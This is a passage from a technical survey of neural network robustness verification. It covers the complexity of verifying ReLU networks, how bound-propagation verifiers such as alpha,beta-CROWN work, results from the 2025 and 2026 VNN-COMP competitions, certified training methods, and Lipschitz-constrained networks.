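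For a malware detector, the worst case is the right measure, because an attacker who finds one file that gets through can send it to everyone. A low failure rate under random edits would be almost useless for estimating this risk. The worst case is also the right measure for any system whose opponents can test many inputs or study a copy of the network. The test set attack that Gilmer and colleagues describe is an exception, because its success depends on the ordinary error rate.

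Some systems face both an attacker and random noise. For example, an attacker may put a sticker on a road sign but cannot control the noise in the camera that photographs it. A suitable requirement is that, for every permitted sticker a, the label of x + a + δ is correct with probability at least 1 − ρ over the random camera noise δ. Sampling can check this for one sticker at a time, but a guarantee for all stickers requires a proof.

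## How far exact verification scales

The time a sound and complete verifier needs to check a ball of inputs depends largely on the network's neurons. In most networks that researchers verify, a neuron computes a weighted sum z of the previous layer's outputs and then outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z), where ReLU stands for rectified linear unit. The neuron is on if z is positive and off otherwise.

Once we fix which neurons are on, the network is a linear function, and a program can look for a counterexample by linear programming, a standard method that stays fast even with many variables. But different inputs in the ball may switch on different neurons. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, which allows up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, on/off patterns. Only unstable neurons, those whose z can be positive for some inputs in the ball and negative for others, add to the count. Ten unstable neurons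 give at most 1,024 patterns, which a computer can check one by one, but 100 give up to 2^100, or about 10^30, which is too many to check.

### A logic puzzle inside a network

A cleverer method might avoid going through the patterns, but probably not for every network. In the Reluplex paper, Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property is NP-complete. A method that always decided this quickly could also be used to quickly solve many other problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

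One such problem is the logic puzzle 3-SAT. It consists of clauses with three terms each, such as (a or b or c) and (not-a or not-b or c), and the task is to choose true or false for every variable so that all clauses are true. Wurm shows how to build a ReLU network from any such puzzle:

1. Each variable becomes an input v between 0 and 1. The network computes 2·ReLU(v − 0.5) for "a" and 2·ReLU(0.5 − v) for "not-a". At least one of these two numbers is always zero.
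2. For each clause, the network adds the numbers for its three terms and caps the sum at 1. Two ReLUs can do this, since ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1) equals s between 0 and 1 and stays at 1 above that.
3. The output is the sum over all n clauses.

If the puzzle has a solution, setting its true variables to 1 and its false ones to 0 gives an output of n. In the example, a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0 make both clauses true, so the output is 2. If the puzzle has no solution, every input leaves at least one clause at zero, so the output is at most n − 1.

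Adding two class scores turns this into a question about local robustness. Class B's score is the network's output, and class A's score is fixed at n − 0.5. When every input coordinate is 0.5, all the numbers in step 1 are zero, so B scores 0 and the label is A. The ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around this point contains every point whose coordinates are all between 0 and 1. Some point in the ball gets the label B exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every 3-SAT puzzle fast.

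This result concerns the worst case and does not give a network size beyond which verification fails. One VNN-COMP benchmark contains 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables and 500 clauses. Kaulen and colleagues report that three tools solved all 100 in 2025, while others solved fewer than 60.

### How the difficulty depends on the definition

Wurm compares the definitions of robustness from the second section. Under the ℓ∞ norm, checking classification robustness, standard robustness or Lipschitz robustness of a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. This means that whenever the property fails, a short proof can show it, but no such proof is known for every case where the property holds. The proof of a failure specifies which neurons are on and which output condition fails, and linear programming can quickly confirm that some input matches both.

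If every neuron outputs its weighted sum without applying a ReLU, the three checks take polynomial time under the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute differences) and the ℓ∞ norm. A large number of pixels therefore does not by itself make the problem hard.

Verifying standard robustness over the whole input space is also co-NP-complete under ℓ∞, so in theory it is no harder than verifying local robustness. In practice it is much harder, because a global check requires two copies of the network. For an ACAS Xu network, this raises the number of neurons from 300 to 600, which squares the number of possible activation patterns.

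For the ℓ2 norm, Wurm shows that classification and standard robustness are at least as hard to check as for ℓ∞, but leaves open whether they are harder. An ℓ2 ball has a curved surface, so the conditions on the input are no longer linear. This is probably a minor obstacle for classification robustness, because once the activation pattern is fixed, finding the nearest input with another label is a convex quadratic problem that can be solved quickly.

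Verification may be much harder for networks with other kinds of neuron. Wurm notes that if a network uses functions like the exponential, verifying it might be as hard as a problem not known to be solvable by any algorithm, however slow. Vision transformers, image classifiers built from the same components as language models, contain such functions.

### A worked example

Most verifiers try to avoid checking every pattern by first computing a cheap lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, the label cannot change. A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show how this works and where it fails. Let x lie between −1 and 1, let h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(x), and let the margin be

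0.25 + h₁ − h₂.

The two neurons always have the same output, so the margin is 0.25 for every x and the network is robust. A verifier that treats the neurons separately does not have this information.

Interval bounds keep only a lowest and a highest value for each quantity. Since x lies between −1 and 1, both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1. The worst combination is h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1, which gives 0.25 − 1 = −0.75. No input produces this combination, but because the bound is negative, the verifier cannot prove robustness.

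The triangle relaxation keeps some of the connection between a neuron's output and its input. For x between −1 and 1, the smallest convex shape containing the graph of ReLU(x) is a triangle with corners at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). If h is the neuron's output, the lower edges are h = 0 and h = x, and the upper edge is h = (x + 1)/2. At x = 0, the triangle allows any h between 0 and 0.5. The worst case is now h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0.5, which gives a bound of 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. This bound is better but still not enough for a proof.

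The verifier can now split the problem by the sign of x. If x is zero or negative, both neurons output 0 and the margin is 0.25. If x is zero or positive, both output x and the margin is 0.25 + x − x = 0.25. The margin is positive in both cases, which together cover every input, so the network is robust.

Splitting helps much less with interval bounds alone. For x between 0 and 1, intervals still allow h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1, because the bounds do not capture the fact that both neurons output x. Proving robustness there would require cutting the range into pieces shorter than 0.25.

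### How α,β-CROWN combines bounds, splits and cuts

α,β-CROWN won VNN-COMP in both 2025 and 2026. Its developers' account, which Ladner and colleagues reproduce, names linear bound propagation, branch and bound, and cutting planes as its main components. All of them can be followed on the two-neuron network.

Linear bound propagation replaces each unstable ReLU by two straight lines, one that never lies above the curve and one that never lies below it. In the example, the upper line is (x + 1)/2. The lower line can be αx for any slope α from 0 to 1. To get a lower bound on the margin, the tool uses the lower line for h₁ and the upper line for h₂:

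0.25 + αx − (x + 1)/2 = −0.25 + (α − 0.5)x.

For the worst x between −1 and 1, this equals −0.25 − |α − 0.5|. The bound is −0.75 at α = 0 or α = 1, no better than with intervals, and −0.25 at α = 0.5, as good as with the triangle. The tool uses gradient ascent to search for slopes that tighten the bound. Every slope in the range gives a valid bound, so a poor search can only make the bound looser.

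In a deep network, the tool starts from the margin and works backwards, replacing each layer with lines until it has a linear function of the input. It then finds the worst input in the ball, which is easy because the function is linear. These steps are all matrix calculations, which a graphics processor can do for many problems at once.

If the bound is negative, branch and bound takes over:

1. Choose an unstable neuron and split the problem into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off.
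2. Compute a new bound for each case. Drop the cases whose bound is positive, since they contain no counterexample.
3. Split the remaining cases again.

The search ends when no cases are left, when the tool finds a counterexample, or when time runs out. Once every neuron in a case is fixed, the network is linear there and the tool can solve the case exactly, so the method is complete for ReLU networks. At worst, the search visits every activation pattern, but a positive bound near the start removes all the patterns below it at once.

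Each split adds a condition on the input, and the β in the tool's name refers to how it uses these conditions. Suppose the tool fixes the first neuron as on, so that h₁ = x, but keeps the old upper line for h₂. The margin is then at least −0.25 + 0.5x, which has a worst value of −0.75 over the full range of x. The split requires x ≥ 0, so subtracting βx for any β ≥ 0 cannot raise the expression, and the result is still a valid lower bound. With β = 0.5, the x terms cancel and the bound improves to −0.25. Fixing the second neuron as well raises the bound to 0.25. The tool adjusts β and the slopes together by gradient ascent, so it does not have to solve a separate linear program for every case.

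A cutting plane is an additional inequality that holds for the real network but excludes some of the impossible combinations in the relaxation. For the two-neuron network, adding h₁ ≥ h₂ proves a margin of 0.25 without any split. Useful cuts are harder to find in large networks, but the search itself can supply some. For example, if the tool has proved that no counterexample has neurons 5 and 9 both on, it can add this fact as a constraint in all other cases.

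For networks with few inputs, a verifier can split the input ranges instead of the neurons. Halving each of the five ranges in an ACAS Xu problem gives 32 smaller boxes, but doing the same for the 3,072 ranges of a CIFAR-10 image would give 2^3072. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, therefore splits the inputs of small problems and the neurons of larger ReLU networks.

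Results on the ACAS Xu networks illustrate the progress since Reluplex. Reluplex's verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues gave each tool 116 seconds per problem, and three tools solved all 186 problems.

### The 2025 competition

In VNN-COMP, an instance is a combination of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. The time limits in a benchmark can total at most six hours, so a benchmark with 200 instances can allow an average of at most 108 seconds per instance.

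The best tool on each benchmark gets a score of 100, and the others get scores in proportion to their points, so a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080. Tools get no bonus for speed. Benchmarks that at least half of the teams vote for form the regular track, and the rest form an extended track with its own ranking. Teams tune their tools to the benchmarks but must fix the settings before the organisers publish the final test sets.

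Seven tools completed the 2025 neural network verification competition (VNN-COMP). On the 16 regular benchmarks, α,β-CROWN scored 1,566.9 out of 1,600, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2, PyRAT with 1,228.4 and CORA with 987.2. α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of the 2,699 regular instances, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in 1,082.

This 95% is less impressive than it looks because 1,080 of the solved instances came from one benchmark, the sentence classifiers described earlier, which have only about 4,000 parameters. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some benchmarks of very different sizes, including two from the extended track (the vision transformers and VGG-16). CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and VGG-16 is an ImageNet classifier.

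| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 1–150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

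The tool solved every instance on VGG-16, the largest network, but that benchmark has only 18 instances, and in some of them only one pixel varies. On transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters, the tool left more than a third of the instances undecided.

The α,β-CROWN team also designed the transformer benchmark and had to simplify its two networks considerably. They have two or three layers with three attention heads each, and use a simpler component in place of layer normalisation. They are only 60% and 62% accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The ℓ∞ radius is 1/255, or one grey level. Even so, α,β-CROWN proved only 125 of the 200 instances within the 100-second limit, while PyRAT proved 83 and NeuralSAT 67.

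### The 2026 competition

In the 2026 competition, the regular track grew to 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances and now included the vision transformers and VGG-16. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN won again, with 2,344.0 of 2,400 possible points. It solved 3,164 instances, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The percentage was slightly lower than in 2025, but the set of benchmarks had changed, so the difference does not indicate a decline.

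The CIFAR-100 benchmark allows a better comparison because it kept the same two networks and 100-second time limit. α,β-CROWN solved 129 of 200 instances in 2025 and 160 in 2026. NeuralSAT went from 112 to 137 and PyRAT from 86 to 119. The benchmark selects its images at random, so an easier selection may explain part of the gain, but chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large.

A newcomer, Vibecheck, came second with 2,278.6 points and 3,108 solved instances. Developers at Stony Brook University built it within two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. It combines known techniques, such as optimised slopes, with a new branch-and-bound solver for GPUs. Building a competitive verifier has evidently become much quicker, although the underlying methods are largely the same.

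The organisers also included a deliberately simple baseline, SuperSimple, which runs a PGD attack and then computes linear bounds with optimised slopes, without ever splitting a problem. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. Counterexamples are thus usually easy to find when they exist, and most of the effort goes into proofs. The lack of splitting does not explain the whole gap, because SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor and entered only 17 of the 24 benchmarks.

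### What a solve rate measures

A tool solves an instance if it gives a correct answer, either a proof or a counterexample. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 43 of 45 instances (96%) on the traffic-sign benchmark, all with counterexamples, so this high solve rate includes no proofs of robustness.

The choice of instances further separates the two quantities. For the CIFAR-100 benchmark, the designers removed all images that plain linear bounds could verify. About 18% of the remaining instances have known adversarial examples, which they kept to catch tools that claim false proofs. For the vision transformers, they also removed every image on which PGD found an adversarial example in 1,000 restarts of 100 steps each, leaving only images that were hard to verify and hard to attack.

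In the first section's example of 1,000 test images, a verifier proved robustness for 550 and left 150 undecided. A benchmark with the transformer designers' filter would contain only these 150. If a better tool proved 90 of them and ran out of time on the rest, its solve rate would be 60%, but the network's certified accuracy would rise from 55% to 64%. Calculating either number from the other requires knowing what the designers removed.

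A benchmark added in 2026 shows how strongly the choice of instances can affect the share a verifier solves. Its designer, Konstantin Kaulen, trained six convolutional networks for certified robustness and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The tool timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 properties, or 5%. For the competition, he selected ten properties per network, including three that had timed out and three that had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of these 60 instances, or 63%, the best result of any tool.

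Even a few timeouts can make it impossible to tell which of two networks is more robust. At a radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, one of Kaulen's networks had a certified accuracy of 66.0% with 6.6% of the images undecided, so its true robust accuracy lies between 66.0% and 72.6%. A wider version of the same network had a certified accuracy of 60.3% with 14.3% undecided, so its true robust accuracy lies between 60.3% and 74.6%. The wider network has the lower certified accuracy but may be more robust. At 1,000 seconds each, the 2,994 timeouts took almost 35 days of computing time.

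### Sharing work between inputs

To measure certified accuracy, a verifier has to solve nearly the same problem for thousands of images, and it usually starts from scratch each time. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) describes earlier attempts to reuse some of the work. In one, Fischer and colleagues (2022) first verify a large set of training images, often several thousand. They use the results to build templates, which are regions in an intermediate layer from which the network provably always outputs the same label. For a new image, the verifier computes bounds only up to that layer. If the bounds lie inside a template, the proof is complete.

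Preparing the templates takes several hours, so the method saves time only if many similar images follow. It also relies on incomplete verification, so it fails to verify some robust images. Ugare and colleagues (2022) reuse proofs for approximate versions of the same network instead of for new images.

Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen wanted to share work without giving up exact answers. Their verifier, BaVerLy, proceeds as follows:

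1. It forms a small group of images that have the same label and switch on similar neurons.
2. It analyses each ball separately up to an intermediate layer and merges the results there.
3. A solver examines the rest of the network for the whole group at once. It either proves that all the balls are robust or identifies one that may not be.
4. BaVerLy removes the suspicious ball from the group, checks it separately and continues with the others, reusing what it has learned so far.

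BaVerLy verifies images in groups and adjusts the group size as it runs, based on which sizes have worked. On fully connected and convolutional networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, it was 2.3 times as fast on average as checking the images one by one. In the best case, it was 4.1 times as fast and reduced the total time from 24 hours to 6.

BaVerLy merges the balls of similar images in deeper layers, because images with the same label tend to become more alike there. At the input, even the closest pair of MNIST test images is 0.33 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, much more than the usual radius. A set that contained both balls would also contain many images that belong to neither, and the verifier might find a counterexample among those.

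Merging can also slow verification by creating unstable neurons. Suppose that a neuron's weighted sum lies between 0.2 and 1 for one ball and between −1 and −0.2 for another. The neuron is stable in each ball, always on in the first and always off in the second. In the merged set, the sum ranges from −1 to 1, so the verifier may have to consider the on and off cases separately. Merging four balls replaces four searches with one, so it saves at most a factor of four. In the worst case, two additional unstable neurons cancel this saving, since each can double the number of cases. A factor of four saves a lot of time on a given test set, but for the same reason the reported speed-up does little to extend exact verification to networks with many more unstable neurons.

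### Network size, input region and training

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard the network is to verify. One VNN-COMP benchmark contains networks with up to 67 million parameters, but many of the weights are zero and there are only two inputs, each between −2 and 2. In 2025, five tools solved all 32 instances. Another benchmark connects an image generator to a second network that estimates a distance from the generated image. The combined networks have up to 68 million parameters and five inputs, and three tools solved all 21 instances.

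Network size matters more when everything else stays the same. Widening Kaulen's network raised the share of timeouts from 6.6% to 14.3% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and from 2.4% to 4.0% on TinyImageNet at 1/255. But the width made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where 1.3% of the properties timed out for both networks.

The size of the input region depends on how many inputs vary and how far each can move. Verifiers can handle wide ranges when there are only a few inputs. A benchmark of safety certificates for control systems requires proofs over the whole state space, which has two to six dimensions, and α,β-CROWN solved all 12 instances in 2025. With many inputs, the ranges usually have to be small. In the MetaRoom benchmark, thousands of pixel values vary, but each changes only slightly because the camera movements are tiny. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 instances.

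For a given network and image, a larger radius makes more neurons unstable and loosens the bounds, so proofs become harder. It also makes attacks easier, because a larger ball contains more inputs. The hardest instances therefore tend to have a radius close to the smallest one at which the label changes. A verifier can be fast at radii well below or well above this value and still time out in between.

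How hard a network is to verify also depends on how it computes its function. Ladner and colleagues describe Relusplitter, a program that makes a network harder to verify by turning stable neurons into unstable ones, without changing the function the network computes. For instance, a neuron whose weighted sum z always lies between 1 and 3 is stable and outputs z. Two unstable neurons can produce the same output, since z = 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z). In the 2025 benchmark of original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN solved 78% of the instances, PyRAT 35% and the verifier nnenum 11%. Rewriting makes verification harder without changing any label, so a timeout is not evidence that a network lacks robustness.

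Training also affects which neurons are unstable, and researchers can use it to make proofs easier. Its effect can even outweigh that of the radius. Kaulen trained each of his two narrower CIFAR-10 networks for a different radius, one for 2/255 and the other for 8/255. The network for 8/255 had far fewer timeouts (1.3% compared with 6.6%), although its radius was four times as large. It was also much less accurate, classifying 57% of ordinary test images correctly compared with 84%.

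## Networks trained or built so that proofs are cheap

Kaulen trained his competition networks to keep an upper bound on their worst-case loss low, which is why α,β-CROWN could finish most of the proofs. Researchers call this certified training. They can also build a network whose scores provably cannot change faster than a fixed rate, so that one run of the network is enough to produce a certificate. With both approaches, proofs take much less computation, but the networks are usually less accurate on ordinary images.

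### Minimising an upper bound on the loss

Robust training tries to minimise the highest loss that any input in the ball can cause. Computing this maximum exactly is as hard as exact verification, so training methods approximate it. Adversarial training uses the loss at the worst point that PGD finds, which may be too low. Certified training uses an upper bound instead. Suppose a verifier has shown that, throughout the ball, the score of the correct label y exceeds that of label j by at least m_j. The usual classification loss is then at most

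L_ver = log(1 + Σ_{j≠y} exp(−m_j)).

If every m_j is positive, the verifier has proved the image robust. Raising any m_j lowers L_ver, so gradient descent on L_ver changes the weights in ways that make proofs succeed.

Most current methods compute m_j with interval bound propagation (IBP). If each input of a layer Wx + b lies within r of a central value c, the outputs lie within |W|r of Wc + b, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For example, if z = 2x₁ − 3x₂ and both x₁ and x₂ are within 0.1 of 1, the centre is −1 and the half-width is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, so z lies between −1.5 and −0.5. Applying ReLU to both ends gives 0, so this neuron is always off for these inputs. Repeating these steps layer by layer takes about as long as running the network twice.

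The two-neuron network from the previous section shows what training on such bounds does. Its neurons both output ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1. If a weight v ≥ 0 multiplies both, the margin is

0.25 + v·h₁ − v·h₂.

The true margin is 0.25 for every v, but the interval bound is 0.25 − v. At v = 1 the bound is −0.75, so L_ver is 1.14, although the true worst-case loss is 0.58. Gradient descent therefore lowers v, and once v is below 0.25 the interval bound proves robustness. Lowering v does no harm here because the two terms cancel. In a real network, minimizing L_ver also shrinks weights that help distinguish the classes.

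Training on L_ver from the start is unstable, so most methods begin with the ordinary loss and then increase ε slowly from zero. The original IBP method also kept some weight on the ordinary loss while ε increased, which later work dropped. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned four methods with 300 training runs per method and setting, and found that keeping that weight gives better results.

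### Why looser bounds can train better

The best current training methods use interval bounds, which are among the loosest, even though tighter bounds stay closer to the true worst-case loss. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović et al., 2022) attributes this to two other properties of a bound: whether it changes continuously as the weights change, and how sensitive it is to them.

Linear bounds can jump when the weights change slightly, even for a single neuron. Suppose the neuron's weighted sum z ranges from −1 to u, with u close to 1. A common version of linear bounds puts a line αz below the ReLU, with α = 1 if u is above 1 and α = 0 otherwise, to minimise the area between the upper and lower lines. At u = 0.99 the lower line is 0, so the lower bound on the neuron's output is 0. At u = 1.01 the lower line is z, so the bound falls to −1. A tiny change in the weights has loosened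 the bound by 1, and the jump does not show up in the gradient. The interval lower bound is 0 in both cases.

Linear bounds are also more sensitive to weight changes than interval bounds, which depend on the weights in a simpler way. The slope of each upper line depends on the neuron's range, which depends on all the weights in earlier layers. After a modest training step, the bound may therefore be quite different from the value predicted using the gradient.

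Tighter bounds sometimes give better results than looser ones. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers and linear bounds for the final output. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues obtained 76.3% ordinary accuracy and 60.9% certified accuracy with CROWN-IBP, compared with 71.4% and 55.5% with plain IBP. At 8/255 the two methods were almost equal, and CROWN-IBP did best when the weight on its linear bounds fell almost to zero by the end of training.

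### What single-neuron relaxations cannot do

The triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU, but a verifier using it still could not prove the two-neuron network robust without a split, because it relaxes each neuron separately. A better relaxation of each neuron would therefore not remove the problem.

In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman and colleagues (2019) computed the best bound that any method of this kind can achieve for a range of MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, using more than 22 years of processor time. These bounds hardly narrowed the gap between what attacks could break and what could be proved, for both normally and robustly trained networks.

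A verifier can compute tighter bounds by splitting cases or adding constraints that link several neurons, but this is usually too slow to repeat for every image throughout training. Certified training instead changes the network until a crude bound is good enough, which can reduce the network's accuracy.

### Mixing an attack with a bound

Recent methods try to reduce the pressure on the weights by combining the attack loss with the interval bound. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average,

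α·L_ver + (1 − α)·L_adv,

where L_adv is the loss at the point that PGD finds. In the two-neuron example with v = 1, L_ver is 1.14 and L_adv is 0.58, so α = 0.1 gives 0.63. The true worst-case loss always lies between L_adv and L_ver, and α determines how far training moves from one towards the other.

SABR first runs PGD, then computes interval bounds over a small box near the point PGD found, instead of over the whole ball. If PGD ends at x = 0.5 in the example and the small box runs from 0.4 to 0.6, both neurons output between 0.4 and 0.6. The lower bound on the margin is then 0.25 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.05, compared with −0.75 for the full range. Because this bound is already positive, training puts much less pressure on v to shrink.

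Neither loss is an upper bound on the worst case any more. The final result is still sound, because a separate verifier checks the finished network, but the proofs become harder. According to figures collected by Kaulen and colleagues, CROWN, which uses linear bounds without splitting, proves the original MTL-IBP network robust on 51.4% of CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255, while a complete verifier reaches 63.2%. At 8/255, the figures are 34.6% and 35.4%.

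Complete verification also takes a lot of computing time. Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours to check the best MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours, and the same networks still came out ahead. They recommend aiming for networks that are quick to verify rather than allowing more time to prove a few more images robust.

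### A certificate from the margin

Networks with a known Lipschitz constant need no separate verifier. If the list of scores F(x) changes by at most L times the ℓ2 distance between two inputs, and x has margin M, no change shorter than

M / (L√2)

can alter the label. The proof takes only a few steps. Let y be the predicted label and j any other label. A change δ in the input changes the scores by a list v, whose length is at most L‖δ‖. The difference F_y − F_j changes by v_y − v_j, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

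|v_y − v_j| ≤ √2·‖v‖ ≤ √2·L·‖δ‖.

The difference is at least M at x, so it stays positive if √2·L·‖δ‖ is less than M. Because this holds for every j, no other label can score higher than y.

The factor √2 comes from the worst case, in which y's score falls by a and j's score rises by a. The vector of score changes then has length √2·a, and the difference between the two scores shrinks by 2a. For the digit classifier with a margin of 1.5, the certified radius would be 1.06 if L were 1, but 0.011 if L were 100. The network has already computed the margin, so the certificate takes almost no extra computation.

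A large margin certifies only a small radius if L is large. Brau and colleagues illustrate this with a CIFAR-10 image and two networks. An ordinary network, ResNet-56, has a margin of 10.2 at the image, but the margin falls to zero and the label changes within a distance of about 0.07. L√2 must therefore be at least 10.2/0.07, or about 146, for ResNet-56, so even an exact calculation of L could not certify a radius above about 0.07. A network with L = 1 certifies a radius of about 0.24 with a margin of only 0.34.

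A standard upper bound on L, the product of all the layers' largest amplification factors, is far from tight in practice. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the bound is 2 × 2 = 4. In a network with 50 layers that each amplify by up to 1.2, the bound is about 9,000.

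### Keeping L at 1

The product bound causes no such problem if every layer has a factor of exactly 1. A linear layer achieves this if its matrix W is orthogonal, meaning that WᵀW is the identity matrix. It then rotates or reflects its input without changing any distance. Keeping each factor below 1 would also prevent the product from growing, but the differences between inputs could become too small. If each of 50 layers shrinks every difference by 10%, only about 0.5% of the original difference remains, and the margin shrinks with it.

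The functions between the linear layers also have to preserve distances as far as possible. ReLU never increases a distance, but it maps all negative numbers to zero, which erases the differences between them. Many Lipschitz networks instead use MaxMin, which puts the larger number in each pair first. For example, it turns both (3, −1) and (−1, 3) into (3, −1). MaxMin is not linear, but it keeps the length of every input.

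Ordinary gradient descent would soon make W non-orthogonal. One remedy is to add a penalty on WᵀW − I to the loss, but this keeps W only close to orthogonal. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, compute W from another matrix V by the formula

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

For example, if V is the single column (3, 4), the rows of W are (0.28, −0.96) and (−0.96, −0.28). This matrix turns (1, 1), which has length √2, into (−0.68, −1.24), which also has length √2. W is orthogonal for every V with linearly independent columns, so gradient descent can adjust V freely. Image networks mostly use convolutions, which apply the same small filter at every position. For their network, BRONet, Lai and colleagues convert these to the frequency domain, where a convolution becomes a separate matrix multiplication for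 each frequency, and apply the formula there.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trains the orthogonal matrices directly. It removes the part of the gradient that would break orthogonality, then multiplies the current matrix by a small rotation. Computing the rotation exactly takes a lot of computation, so the method approximates it with the first few terms of a series and corrects the accumulated error after each pass through the training data.

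LipNeXt also replaces convolutions with shifts, which are much simpler. The paper proves that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only move the image horizontally or vertically, and possibly flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, in four directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 85.0% to 62.2%, because the network can no longer combine information from neighbouring positions. These simplifications let a billion-parameter LipNeXt process the ImageNet training set in 8.9 minutes on eight H100 processors, while BRONet needs 10.5 minutes with 86 million parameters.

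### Training for a wide margin

A network with Lipschitz constant L = 1 can still have margins too small for useful certificates. Certifying an ℓ2 radius of ε requires a margin of √2·ε, which is 0.20 for ε = 36/255 and 1.41 for ε = 1. A simple way to encourage this margin is to subtract √2·ε from the correct label's score during training, so that the loss remains substantial when that label leads by less.

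Leino and colleagues build the requirement into their abstaining classifier. They give the abstain answer, ⊥, its own score, equal to the highest score a competing label could reach under the worst change within ε, allowing for the drop in the predicted label's own score. They then train the network as usual but always count ⊥ as wrong, so the network can avoid this error only by being correct with a sufficient margin.

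Lai and colleagues argue that a Lipschitz network cannot give every image a large margin, so their loss gives less weight to images that already have one. On ImageNet, the loss raised an earlier network's certified accuracy at radius 36/255 from 35.3% to 36.6%, and its ordinary accuracy from 47.3% to 47.8%.

### Certified accuracy and its price

The table shows, in per cent, some of the highest certified accuracies that Lai, Hu, Kaulen and their colleagues report for their networks. "Clean" means accuracy on unchanged test images. The certificates are deterministic, meaning they involve no random sampling.

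| Dataset | Norm and radius | Network | Generated training images | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | BRONet, 68 million parameters | no | 81.6 | 70.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | LipNeXt, 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | BRONet, 68 million | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | LipNeXt, 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 108/255 | LipNeXt, 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 55.8 |
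| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | no | 79.9 | 64.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | no | 54.2 | 35.3 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | BRONet, 86 million | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | LipNeXt, 2 billion | no | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | LipNeXt, 2 billion | no | 41.0 | 22.4 |

The MTL-IBP figures are somewhat too high because Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test set, as is common. One of Kaulen's competition networks did slightly better at 2/255, with 84% clean and 66.0% certified accuracy.

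The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ rows measure robustness to different sets of perturbations. An ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 allows all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image to change by 2 levels out of 255, which gives an ℓ2 distance of 2 × √3072 levels, or about 111/255. So even an ℓ2 certificate for 108/255 does not quite cover the ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255.

The loss in accuracy depends on the radius and the dataset. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested classified 94.9% of unchanged images correctly. The best LipNeXt is about 2 points below that, but it was trained on extra images. MTL-IBP is 15 points below at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 and 41 points below at 8/255. On ImageNet, a standard ResNet-50 with about 25 million parameters classifies 76% to 80% of images correctly, depending on how it is trained. LipNeXt has about 80 times as many parameters, but is roughly 20 points worse at the smaller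 radius and more than 35 points worse at the larger one.

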